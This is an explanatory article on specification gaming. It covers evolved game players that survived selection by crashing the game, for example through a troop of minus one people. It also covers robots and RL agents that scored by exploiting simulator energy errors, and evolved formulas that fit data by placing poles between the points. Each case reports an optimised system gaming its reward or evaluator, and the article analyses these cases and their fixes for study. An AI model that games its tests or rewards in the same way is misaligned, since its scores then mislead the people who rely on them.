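Each player commands heroes and troops on a map divided into tiles. A troop is a group of people who harvest, build or fight. Heroes can do the same work less efficiently and can also hire new troops in settlements. Every person eats one unit of food per turn. Troops cost one gold piece per person per turn, and each hero costs 100.

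The evolved players sent their orders to a server, which worked out the results and returned only what a human player's units could see. A player therefore had no access to the game's code or memory and could crash the game only through orders that a human could also have given.

No player could store a reaction to every possible position, because the map alone has trillions of variations. Instead, teams of six or seven undergraduates each spent three months writing a decision-making program, and evolution set its parameters. There were three of these programs:

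- In the Swarm player, every unit decides for itself. Drives such as hunger, loneliness, curiosity and fear raise or lower the probability of each action.
- The Councillor player works like a cabinet. Specialists in war, infrastructure, expansion and resources submit wish lists, and the program shares out resources and workers by priority.
- The Reactive player searches each turn's report for known situations, such as enemies at the border or a shortage of supplies, and uses its genes to choose a response.

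### Selection by deletion

Salge and colleagues had no formula for measuring how well a program plays Rise of Atlantis, so they let the players compete. They started with 128 random players, paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left. They then crossed random pairs of survivors to produce new players, with about one mutation in each. They repeated this cycle for about 24 hours. After 20 generations, the evolved players were clearly better than random ones.

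Players have no scores under this scheme. The program chooses parents at random from the 32 survivors, so a player only needs to avoid losing. One that wins every match by a wide margin is no more likely to become a parent than one that barely survives.

An average player survives a round with probability 32/128, or one in four. Other players' chances depend on *L*, their probability of losing any given match. When *n* players are left, a random match includes a particular player with probability 2/*n* and eliminates it with probability 2*L*/*n*. The player's chance of surviving all 96 deletions, which take the population from 128 to 32, is about one quarter raised to the power 2*L*. The table applies this formula to invented players, assuming that a crashed match eliminates nobody and that crashes are rare in the rest of the population.

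| Player | Matches it crashes | Finished matches it loses | All matches it loses (*L*) | Chance of surviving the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | None | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average, sometimes crashes the game | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Very weak, often crashes the game | 75% | 90% | 22.5% | 54% |
| Always crashes the game | 100% | None finished | 0% | 100% |

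An average player that crashes half its matches benefits as much as if it had learned to win three matches in four. A very weak player that crashes the game often enough survives more reliably than one that wins three in four.

The assumption about crashed matches matters because Salge and colleagues do not say explicitly how the program handled them. If it had deleted both players, one that always crashed the game would have survived only about one round in 16. If it had deleted one of the two at random, crashing would have helped only players that would otherwise lose more than half their matches. The researchers write that losing made a player more likely to be "killed", so crashing was an advantage. This fits best with a program that deleted neither player or counted the crash as the opponent's loss.

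If the program deleted neither player, a crash also saved the opponent. Selection still favored the player that caused the crash, because it benefited from every crash it caused, while any one opponent benefited only when the two met.

A single gene that always crashed the game would have spread quickly. Suppose the 32 survivors stay in the population while it refills to 128. Each surviving gene then ends up with four times as many copies on average, so a single copy would become 4, then 16, then 64. The experiment would then have stalled, because the population could never shrink to 32 if 64 players could not lose. Salge and colleagues report no stall. The evolved crashes may have happened in only some matches, or depended on several genes that crossover tended to separate, or the team may have fixed each bug before it spread that far.

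### A troop of minus one people

Several players evolved ways to crash the game, and Salge and colleagues describe the most memorable one in detail. It depends on how the game counts the people in each troop. The game stores the count as a whole number, subtracts one when someone dies, and erases the troop if the count reaches zero.

The crash starts when a player leaves a hero without food for so long that the hero comes close to death and becomes worse at every task, including hiring. When this hero hires a troop in a settlement, the game calculates the number of recruits from the hero's efficiency, and the result can be zero. The game should not have created a troop with no recruits, but it added an empty troop to the map.

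One death then reduced the count from 0 to −1. The game erased troops whose count fell to zero, so this one, at −1, stayed. Salge and colleagues call it a zombie unit. It could not die, it produced food and gold every turn, and it crashed the game when the server simulated a battle.

They do not explain the income, but the upkeep rule would account for it. If the game calculates upkeep by multiplying the number of people by one unit of food and one gold piece, a troop of −1 people adds one of each to the player's stores. That gain is tiny, since a single hero costs 100 gold a turn. The crash probably helped the player much more. It happened in battles, and a player in danger of losing is likely to be fighting one, so the crash may often have come when the player needed it.

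The bug came from the game's rules for troop sizes, which did not account for a troop that began at zero. It was not integer wraparound, since −1 is well within the range of an ordinary signed integer and the computer did the subtraction correctly. The game could have removed the zombie by erasing any troop with zero or fewer people, or prevented it by never creating an empty troop.

Salge and colleagues say human testers would probably have missed the bug, because it combines several things that people instinctively avoid. Someone who notices a starving hero feeds it, or at least doesn't send it out to recruit. A badly tuned program lacks that instinct and can starve its heroes by hiring more people than it can support. If the resulting crash ends the match without a loser, the player survives, and so do the genes that led to the crash.

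### The grain strategy

Another evolved strategy exploited the game's economy without crashing the game. The player hired as many troops as it could and sent them all to harvest grain, which is freely available and grows back. The troops ate some of the grain, and the player sold the rest at the nearest settlement and used the money to hire more troops, so the army grew exponentially.

The game set prices in each settlement by local supply and demand, which should have prevented this by making grain almost worthless once the player had sold the villagers large amounts they would never use. But grain normally sold for only two gold pieces and no price could fall below one, so the price could only halve, however much the player sold.

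Salge and colleagues give no figures for harvests or hiring costs, but an invented example shows why the minimum price mattered. Suppose each person harvests five units of grain per turn. One unit feeds the harvester, and the other four sell for one gold piece each, which leaves three gold pieces after the harvester's wage of one. If a recruit costs 30, every ten harvesters pay for one new person per turn, and the army grows by 10 per cent. After 100 turns, 100 people would become more than a million, if land and recruits didn't run out first. The evolved players' matches lasted 300 turns on average. Without the minimum price, the strategy would start losing money once grain fell below a quarter of a gold piece per unit, because four units would no longer cover the wage.

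The grain strategy disappeared when the team changed the minimum price. Under the old minimum, the grain players beat their opponents by the rules as written, whereas a player that crashed the game might have been hopeless in a match that ran to the end. The team removed the grain strategy because it was boring. A human who discovered it would have had to repeat the same few orders for an ever-growing number of troops.

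The price rule is also closer to extremal divergence than the zombie troop is. Prices followed supply at ordinary trade volumes but not at very large ones, and the army's growth pushed sales into that range. The zombie troop required only a zero where the programmers had expected at least one, not a large number.

In a later run, many players hired more troops at the start than they could keep, in exchange for early resources and protection. Salge and colleagues left this unexpected strategy in the game because it was not essential for winning and seemed fun. They also saw that most players gave up goods that depended on iron after the team added costs and requirements to iron production, and stopped training horses once that required a stable. The team could not tell from match results which of these changes were bad for the game. Salge and Mahlmann acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *Relevant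 Information as a Formalised Approach to Evaluate Game Mechanics*, that the method still needs a human to analyse the strategies.

The follow-up paper describes an attempt to automate part of that judgement by measuring how much a player needs to know about the game's state to play well. A strategy that wins without using any such information is probably dominant. In one version of a small test game, some evolved players won more than 60 per cent of their games without this information, and one good strategy was to attack the first enemy group every time.

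Salge and Mahlmann also changed how they scored the players. They had each one play 1,000 games and measured the fraction it won. This would have removed the reward for crashing, because a crashed game would count for no more than a loss.

### Why the simplest player found the most

To the team's surprise, the Swarm player was the most effective of the three at finding both strategies and bugs. Salge and colleagues credit its speed. Its simple decisions took little time to compute, so it could complete more matches, and therefore more generations, in the time allowed. It was also easier to update when the rules changed, while the other two teams struggled to keep up.

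Speed may not be the whole explanation. Programmers had fixed many of the Councillor and Reactive players' decisions in advance, and evolution could not change them. A program with a fixed rule for feeding its heroes would never starve one, however many generations it ran. The Swarm player also chose its actions partly at random, which would lead it into more unusual situations. The paper does not report how many bugs each player found or which kind of player produced the zombie troop, so its results do not separate these explanations. Running all three players for the same number of generations would have helped.

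It is also unclear how much the reward for crashing contributed. *Automatic difficulty management and testing in games* (2019) describes a similar search that found bugs without any apparent reward for them. The experimenters first built 20 game-playing programs by hand. Together, these ran nearly all the gameplay code being tested and showed no remaining defects in five rounds. The experimenters then used them as the starting population for an evolutionary search, which found 19 more defects in 12 hours, including memory corruption and cases where the same starting position led to different results. The search selected for strong opponents, but the experimenters thought the choice of fitness function should not matter much. New combinations of behaviour had run the same code with different inputs and in a different order.

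Random variation might therefore have produced the zombie troop in Rise of Atlantis too. Selection would then have made it common, and so easier for the team to notice. The team might miss a bug that harmed the player, such as a sequence of orders that wrongly deleted the player's own army, because that player would lose and selection would remove it.

### A bug hunt or a case of cheating?

The crashes later entered the AI safety literature through *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that met an objective as written but missed its purpose. The entry, titled "Strategy game beta testing", consists of two sentences, taken from the 2008 paper, about why crashing was an advantage. It doesn't mention the zombie troop or that the team wanted to find bugs.

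The case still belongs on the list if the objective was to evolve strong players. Each player that survived by crashing the game took one of 32 places that could have gone to a better player, and the search for dominant strategies depended on good players. The debugging in Braunschweig was intended, unlike the "unintended debugging" in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, but the selection rule rewarded it only by accident.

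Game companies now use learning programs for similar work. At Electronic Arts, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues trained programs to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26 (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). Twenty runs of ordinary training found only two ways to score. When the experimenters stopped rewarding shots similar to those already found, the programs found many more, including six exploits that human testers had also found. But different runs found different sets of shots, so Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from a later run does not prove that a repair worked. The disappearance of the grain strategy does not prove that its repair worked either, although in that case the arithmetic gives a separate reason to believe it did.

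Other test systems separate finding a bug from benefiting from it. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Wuji detected bugs with four automatic checks based on 1,349 real bugs, and it found three previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed.

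In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) at Riot Games gave language models a tool for reporting problems as they played. If a crash stops play, the model can file a report and the session ends. The model doesn't have to beat an opponent or survive in a population. The two best models each found 31 of 48 planted bugs, and one of them also found 11 that nobody had planted.

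## Simulated physics that gave away energy without limit

A simulator conserves energy only as far as its formulas and arithmetic allow. People who evolve walking robots don't think to write a rule against gaining energy from nothing, because no real robot can do it. In the cases below, a candidate improved its score either by gaining energy that no real object could have had or by reaching a lower energy than any real object could.

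### Carbon atoms stacked on one point

William Punch of Michigan State University worked with physicists who hoped to find new arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. Stable structures have low energy, so the search tried to minimise energy. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms to calculate it.

The search reached very low energies by putting every atom at the same point in space. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had not handled that case. The physicists patched the model so atoms could no longer sit on top of one another. The second search again produced very low energies by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

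The account omits the names of the energy model and the second law, and it gives no energies. Lehman and colleagues group the case with the 20-metre lens. The carbon case is an exploit because its model gave a false energy for the stacked atoms, whereas the optical formulas described the lens correctly.

### An energy formula with no lower limit

A common formula for the energy between two atoms, the Buckingham potential, shows how a well-tested model could fail in this way. At a distance *r*, the energy is

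*V*(*r*) = *A* × exp(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants that chemists fit to each pair of elements. The first term is a repulsion that keeps atoms apart, and the second is a weak attraction. As *r* approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at *A*, but the attraction grows without limit because its denominator approaches zero. The total therefore falls towards minus infinity. (Dividing by a number close to zero also spoils many evolved formulas between their data points.)

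The table uses constants for two oxygen atoms from a published model of silica. It leaves out that model's electrical term, which grows too slowly at short range to stop the fall. Distances are in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and energies in electronvolts.

| Distance | Repulsion | Attraction | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.022 | −0.043 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 5.6 | −2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 22.1 | −15.4 | 6.7 |
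| 1 | 88 | −175 | −87 |
| 0.5 | 349 | −11,200 | −10,851 |
| 0.1 | 1,054 | −175 million | −175 million |
| 0 | 1,389 | −infinity | −infinity |

The physically sensible energy minimum is about −0.02 electronvolts, with the atoms near 4 ångströms apart. At shorter distances there is a barrier of about 6.7 electronvolts, more than 200 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. A simulation that starts with separate atoms and follows the forces between them would almost never cross that barrier, so chemists can use the formula for years without trouble.

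A mutation that changes an atom's coordinates at random can cross the barrier in one move, placing the atom half an ångström from its neighbour without passing through the distances in between. Selection favours lower energy, so it keeps the mutant at −10,851 over the alternative at −0.02. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, and each pair that moves closer together inside the barrier lowers the total energy, so the search keeps pulling atoms together until they all sit at one point.

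This is an example of extremal divergence. The formula is accurate at normal distances between atoms but wrong where its value is lowest.

Punch's physicists may have used a different kind of formula, in which the energy can't fall without limit. Suppose a model assigns −5 units to every close pair of atoms, however close they are. A buckyball's 90 bonds would total −450, but 60 atoms at one point would form 1,770 close pairs and total −8,850, so the stacked atoms would score far better. Even a formula whose repulsion grows faster than its attraction can fail at a distance of exactly zero, because both terms become infinite and the total is NaN.

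Chemists usually fix the Buckingham potential in one of two ways. One sets the energy to infinity at every distance inside the peak of the barrier. The other adds a repulsion that grows faster than the attraction as the atoms get closer. In a revised silica model, this term is 113/*r*²⁴ for two oxygen atoms, which raises the energy at 1 ångström from −87 to +26. Forbidding only distances below half an ångström would achieve little, because the search would settle at that limit, where each pair has an energy of −10,851.

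### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that drove their joints. To evolve swimmers, he turned gravity off, added water resistance and rewarded speed. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly, which moved them through the water at impossible speeds.

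Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's numerical integration, the step-by-step calculation of motion from forces. The simulator first used the Euler method, the simplest kind, which worked well for typical motion, but when parts moved fast it accumulated errors that gave the creatures free energy.

The anecdote collection appeared 24 years after Sims published the work, but in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) had already pointed to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Sims does not say on that page whether the twitching swimmers are among them.

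Small parts suited the trick because Sims limited each joint's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it joined. Halving a part's length, width and depth leaves a quarter of the strength but only an eighth of the mass, so the part has twice as much strength per kilogram and can shake faster.

### Why a simulated spring gains energy

A weight on a spring is the simplest case in which to see the error. Let *x* be the distance from the resting point, *v* the velocity and ω the angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring pulls the weight back with an acceleration of −ω²*x*. A computer cannot follow the motion continuously, so it advances in time steps of length *h*. The Euler method calculates the new values from the old ones:

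new *v* = *v* − ω²*xh*

new *x* = *x* + *vh*

For a real spring without friction, the quantity *v*² + ω²*x*² never changes. It is twice the energy per kilogram. After one Euler step, it becomes

(*v* − ω²*xh*)² + ω²(*x* + *vh*)²

Multiplying out the brackets gives −2ω²*xvh* from the first and +2ω²*xvh* from the second. These cancel, and what remains is

(*v*² + ω²*x*²)(1 + ω²*h*²)

So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²*h*². The lecture text *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) gives the same result in a chapter on simulating gravity. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, the size of the swing, so every step multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + ω²*h*²). This factor is always greater than 1, so the simulated spring swings wider with each step.

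Suppose a program simulates a weight on a spring with ω = 10, or about 1.6 swings per second, using a time step of 0.01 seconds. The weight starts at rest with the spring stretched by 1 metre. In the first step, the velocity goes from 0 to −1 metre per second, but the position stays at 1 metre because the program uses the old velocity to update it. The weight is now moving while the spring is still fully stretched, so the energy has risen from 50 to 50.5 joules per kilogram, or 1 per cent. After 10 seconds, or 1,000 steps, the energy has grown about 21,000-fold and the swing reaches 145 metres.

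The table compares this spring with a slower and a faster one over the same 10 seconds.

| ω | Swings per second | Amplitude multiplied at each step by | Amplitude after 10 seconds, from 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.00005 | 1.05 metres |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.005 | 145 metres |
| 50 | 8 | 1.118 | 3 × 10⁴⁸ metres |

An experimenter who tested only the slow spring would see an error of 5 per cent and might accept it. The fast spring would overflow a 32-bit floating-point number after 796 steps, just under eight seconds into the run. For small steps, the amplitude grows by a factor of roughly exp(ω²*hT*/2) over a time *T*, so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step only halves it.

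Sims's creatures also swam against water, whose drag removes energy. Suppose drag cuts the weight's speed by 1 per cent at each step. The energy then changes by an average factor of about 1 − 0.01 + ω²*h*² per step. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the two effects balance at ω = 10. Slower motion dies away, as it should, while faster motion gains energy. This would explain why the method worked for typical swimmers and failed for twitching ones, although a muscle-driven creature is more complicated than a spring.

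The steady growth disappears if the program updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, a method called symplectic or semi-implicit Euler. In the example above, the weight would move to 0.99 metres in the first step instead of staying at 1 metre. *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008) plots both methods for an oscillator with a time step of 1/10. The Euler orbit spirals outwards, while the symplectic Euler orbit is only a slightly distorted ellipse.

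For a spring, such methods are stable only while ω*h* is less than 2, although *Numerical Cosmology* describes them as stable at any step size. At ω*h* = 3, the corrected method multiplies the amplitude by almost 7 at each step. The correction raises the frequency at which the simulation becomes unstable but does not remove the instability. The simulator behind Sims's published creatures used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and shortened the time step when necessary.

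### Bodies that lengthened the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that also adjusted its time step, but based on the number of cells in the robot's body. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps.

When the simulator used a long time step, the robots' lowest cells could sink into the ground before it checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which gave the robots free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

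If the push is proportional to the depth, as with a spring, the stored energy grows with the square of the depth. A cell falling at 1 metre per second can sink up to 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and up to 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds, so the longer step can release a hundred times as much energy.

Unlike with Sims's swimmers, the candidates' genes here determined how accurately the evaluator measured them. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step calculation. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-creation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, warns that off-the-shelf physics engines have their own flaws.

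### The cheetah that cartwheeled until the simulator broke

HalfCheetah is a standard test for learning programs in which a two-dimensional robot with a torso, two legs and six motors must run to the right as fast as possible. The test runs in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* to find out how much a learning program gains from automatic tuning.

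The program, called PETS, trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move. It then uses those predictions to compare many sequences of actions and carries out the most promising one. PETS has settings that a human normally chooses, such as how fast the networks learn and how far ahead the program plans. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to search for better settings. Random search tried 40 combinations, each for 300 trials of 1,000 steps. Another method, Hyperband, tried many combinations briefly and gave more trials to the best.

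The third method, population-based training, was evolutionary. Every five trials, the worst 20 per cent of agents copied the networks and settings of agents in the best 20 per cent. Three quarters of these copies then had their settings slightly altered, and the rest received new random settings. Each agent's score was its average reward over its last three trials.

Some tuned agents learned to move by chaining cartwheels, which was far faster than running, and in some runs the simulator stopped with an overflow error. Four of the researchers reproduce a typical warning in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for a NaN, infinite or huge acceleration at 40.42 seconds. A full run lasts 50 seconds if the robot acts every 0.05 seconds, as it does in the standard version of the task.

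The five best agents scored around 50,000 with population-based training of the network settings. Since the reward is mainly forward speed and a run has 1,000 steps, that is about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Zhang and colleagues report a tenfold improvement over settings tuned by a human expert, but they show the expert's score only as a line on a graph. If the best repeat runs also ended near 50,000, the expert's agent scored about 5,000. For comparison, an automated search in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) raised a different learning program's HalfCheetah score from 3,512 to 7,622.

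The tenfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning improved running. Many tuned agents that ran without cartwheeling scored around 10,000, which would be about twice the expert's score. On Hopper, another MuJoCo task, tuning raised scores by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparable trick there.

The cheetah earned its high reward from the cartwheels before the overflow ended the run, whereas the brake controllers got their scores from the overflow itself. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a curve once the error had ended the runs of a third of the population.

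It is less clear whether the simulator was still accurate just before it failed. The cartwheel may be physically valid for a flat robot that cannot fall sideways, in which case it exploited only the loose wording of the task. Or integration errors may already have been adding speed, as they did for Sims's swimmers. Replaying the same motions with a shorter time step would help show which happened, because it would reduce any speed that came from integration errors. The researchers report no such test, and they attribute the overflow to a bug without identifying the faulty calculation.

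One variant of population-based training, which regularly replaced poor agents with copies of earlier, better ones, tended to prevent the cartwheels. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll, and this variant removed stumbling agents too soon. When Zhang and colleagues used it to tune the planning settings, most agents ended as fast runners scoring around 10,000. Most random-search agents also ended there, so avoiding the exploit did not require a special method. Evolution was not needed to find the exploit either, because random search and Hyperband did better than population-based training when the researchers repeated HalfCheetah runs with the best settings.

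Lambert and colleagues took the result mainly as good news, writing that it shows a much higher ceiling for existing learning programs. But they also call the cartwheel exploitative and ask for new test tasks.

HalfCheetah is still in use. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) runs it with the semi-implicit Euler method in steps of 0.025 seconds, at which an undamped spring would become unstable above about 13 swings per second. Its scoring rule adds one point for each metre per second of forward speed and subtracts three times the square of the torso's pitch angle in radians, which penalizes cartwheels. If the angle keeps accumulating after a full turn, a single cartwheel loses 118 points at every later step, so rolling at 50 metres per second would no longer be a good way to score.

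### Jittering feet and flying cans

Recent cases come mostly from reinforcement learning and robot testing, and many involve contact between objects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 anecdote collection, retells a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020 that also used MuJoCo. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the simulator force it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it to climb into the hiders' shelter. Like Cheney's robots, the trick relied on a collision that the simulator resolved badly, though it removed an obstacle to winning and did not raise a score directly.

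*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports a closer parallel to Sims's twitching swimmers. In simulation, a learned controller earned high rewards by switching its motors between extremes, which made the feet jitter rapidly. The physical robot could not reproduce the movement, which shows that the simulated reward was false but not why. The cause could be an integration error or a motor model that reverses faster than any real motor.

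*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a robot put down a can and, within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot was touching it. That multiplied its kinetic energy by about 12,000. The can flew away, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot. No search had selected for this fault, but in a task that rewarded throwing, it would have produced a top-scoring solution.

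The jump happened between two video frames, so a recording shows the can flying but not what launched it. The researchers built a tool, SIMUGUARD, that records every physics step and flags any object that leaves a contact faster than gravity or the robot's push could have sent it. It then replays the episode exactly and runs it again with one simulation setting changed. A check like this could have caught the push that drove Cheney's robots. Catching the errors in Sims's swimmers would take a different check, such as comparing a creature's energy with the work its muscles had done, because those errors built up through ordinary motion rather than at a contact.

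## Evolved formulas that divide by almost zero between the data points

The Buckingham potential fails at short range because its denominator approaches zero there. Symbolic regression, which evolves a formula to fit a set of measurements, can produce formulas with the same defect. Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a fixed form, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, as Maarten Keijzer's tutorial *GP for Symbolic Regression* explains.

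Each candidate formula is a tree, like Feldt's brake programs, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as + and × where branches meet. Mutation replaces whole branches, and crossover swaps them between trees. The fitness function adds up the errors at the data points, so a lower score is better.

The choice of data points can greatly affect how often runs succeed. Daida, Ampy and colleagues, in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas to fit 50 points from the curve 1 + 3*x* + 3*x*² + *x*³. When the points lay between −1 and 0, 219 of 600 runs matched all 50 to within 0.01, but only 18 of 600 did when the points lay between 0 and 1.

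### Protected division

Mutation and crossover combine branches of a formula without checking their values, so a branch that equals zero can end up as a divisor. The usual remedy is protected division, which comes from John Koza's early work on genetic programming. It returns the ordinary quotient unless the divisor is exactly zero, when it returns a fixed value, usually 1. Every candidate formula therefore produces a number at every data point.

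Keijzer calls protected operators "a BAD idea" because they protect only a single point, not the region around it. Protected division returns 1 when the divisor is 0, but dividing by 0.0001 still multiplies the numerator by 10,000.

### A pole between two measurements

Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*, and someone measures *y* at the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Nine measurements are exact, but the one at 0.5 comes out as 0.48 and the one at 0.6 as 0.62. One candidate is the true formula, *x*. Another is

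*x* + 0.001/(*x* − 0.55)

The second formula has a pole (a point where the denominator is zero) at 0.55, midway between two data points. The table shows what the extra term adds to the true value.

| *x* | Measured? | Divisor, *x* − 0.55 | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | −0.15 | −0.0067 |
| 0.5 | Yes | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.54 | No | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 0.5499 | No | −0.0001 | −10 |
| 0.55 | No | 0 | 1 (the protected value) |
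| 0.5501 | No | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.0067 |

The second formula fits both inaccurate measurements perfectly and is off by less than 0.007 at the other nine points. Its root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, is 0.0037, compared with 0.0085 for the true formula. Selection therefore favors the formula with the pole.

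In exact arithmetic, the formula's error between the data points has no upper limit, and its average squared error over the whole range is infinite. In 64-bit floating point, the extra term reaches about 9 trillion at the representable numbers next to 0.55.

Testing the formula on new data might not reveal this. The extra term is larger than 1 only within 0.001 of the pole, a strip that covers 0.2 per cent of the range. A hundred random test points would all miss that strip about 82 per cent of the time.

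A stricter rule about arithmetic errors wouldn't help either. In *Deep symbolic regression* (2019), where a neural network writes the formulas, any formula that causes an overflow or another floating-point error on the input domain gets a reward of zero. But if the program calculates formulas only at the 11 data points, a formula that divides by almost zero between those points causes no such error and keeps its score.

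### Checking the whole range at once

*Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (Keijzer, 2003) proposed two changes to standard symbolic regression. The first was to check each formula with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

The program starts with the range of each variable and works its way up the tree. If one branch lies between *a* and *b* and the other between *c* and *d*, the rules are:

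- Addition gives the range from *a* + *c* to *b* + *d*.
- Subtraction gives the range from *a* − *d* to *b* − *c*.
- Multiplication gives the range from the smallest to the largest of the four products *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*.
- Division is undefined if the range from *c* to *d* contains zero. Otherwise it gives the range from the smallest to the largest of the four quotients.

In the example, *x* lies between 0 and 1, so *x* − 0.55 lies between −0.55 and 0.45. That range contains zero, so the division is undefined and the program gives the formula the worst possible fitness. If the divisor were *x* + 0.55, it would lie between 0.55 and 1.55. The quotient would lie between about 0.0006 and 0.0018, and the formula would pass.

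The check covers every value in the range, including values that nobody measured, but it also rejects some harmless formulas. For example, it rejects 1/(1 + *x* × *x*) with *x* between −2 and 2, although the divisor is never less than 1. The multiplication rule treats the two copies of *x* as if they could differ, so it allows −2 × 2 and gives *x* × *x* a range from −4 to 4. The divisor then ranges from −3 to 5, which includes zero. Adding a separate squaring operation, whose result is never negative, fixes this case.

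Affine arithmetic refines interval arithmetic by tracking which quantities vary together. It writes a number *x* between 0 and 1 as 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. Both copies of *x* in *x* − *x* contain the same *e*, so the result is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

Keijzer's second change is linear scaling. Before scoring a formula *f*, the program calculates the constants *a* and *b* for which *a* + *bf* fits the data best, so evolution only has to find the shape of the curve.

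### Fifteen test problems

Keijzer tested the two changes on 15 problems with known answers. Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010) used the same problems in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, with 150 runs for each method. Most runs used a population of 500 formulas and up to 25,000 fitness evaluations.

The table shows seven of the problems. A formula that always gives the average answer would have an error of 100 per cent, and a perfect formula would have an error of 0. A run counts as a failure if its best formula has an error above 100 per cent on the test points. "Intervals" means interval arithmetic with linear scaling.

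| True formula | Training error, protected | Training error, intervals | Failed runs, protected | Failed runs, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3*x* sin(2π*x*), from −2 to 2 | 70% | 47% | 64% | 0% |
| *x* to the power *y* | 24% | 11% | 18% | 0% |
| *xy* + sin((*x* − 1)(*y* − 1)) | 15% | 16% | 83% | 11% |
| *x*⁴ − *x*³ + *y*²/2 − *y* | 6% | 4% | 44% | 0% |
| 6 sin(*x*) cos(*y*) | 49% | 36% | 98% | 33% |
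| 8/(2 + *x*² + *y*²) | 68% | 22% | 84% | 10% |
| *x*³/5 + *y*³/2 − *y* − *x* | 28% | 17% | 73% | 8% |

Averaged over all 15 problems, 42 per cent of runs failed with protected operators and 4 per cent with intervals. The third row is the most informative because the two methods had very different failure rates but almost the same training error, so an experimenter who looked only at the fitness scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

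Runs also failed when the true formula had no variable in the denominator. The formula in the fourth row is a polynomial, and the runs with protected operators fitted its training data well, but 44 per cent of them failed.

Keijzer called overfitting "destructive" when the mean squared error on the test points exceeded 100,000. With protected operators, this happened in 71 per cent of runs on 6 sin(*x*) cos(*y*), whose values stay between −6 and 6. The runs trained on 20 random points and the test used a grid of about 360,000, so an error of 190,000 at a single grid point would have been enough to exceed the threshold. With intervals, destructive overfitting occurred on only two of the 15 problems, in 1 or 2 per cent of runs.

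Since the interval runs also used linear scaling, the table does not show how much each change contributed. Scaling cannot remove a pole, because multiplying an infinite value by a constant leaves it infinite. But it may help the search find good formulas without poles. Pennachin and colleagues report that neither change was reliable on its own.

Dick (2017), in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, isolates the effect of the interval check by adding only that check to a standard system. Dick ran the *x*-to-the-power-*y* problem 100 times with each method, using 20 training points and 10,000 test points. With ordinary unprotected operators, 82 runs failed to find a meaningful solution. Protected operators also did badly, while formulas evolved with the interval check worked well on the test points.

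Keijzer's own experiments had an even higher failure rate on this problem, 98 per cent without interval arithmetic. Pennachin and colleagues saw destructive overfitting in at most 7 per cent of their runs on it. They suggest that Keijzer's system was better at fine-tuning constants, which lowers the training error but also makes it easier to place a pole exactly between two data points. Neither group tested this explanation by switching off the fine-tuning.

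### What the interval check misses

The check depends on the accuracy of the ranges it starts from. When Dick estimated them from the training data, interval methods still produced some very bad formulas on three of eight problems. In an ozone data set, the training data often did not cover the test values, so a formula could pass the check and still have a pole within the range of the test data. Dick reran the four worst problems with ranges taken from earlier work or from the complete data, and the destructive overfitting disappeared.

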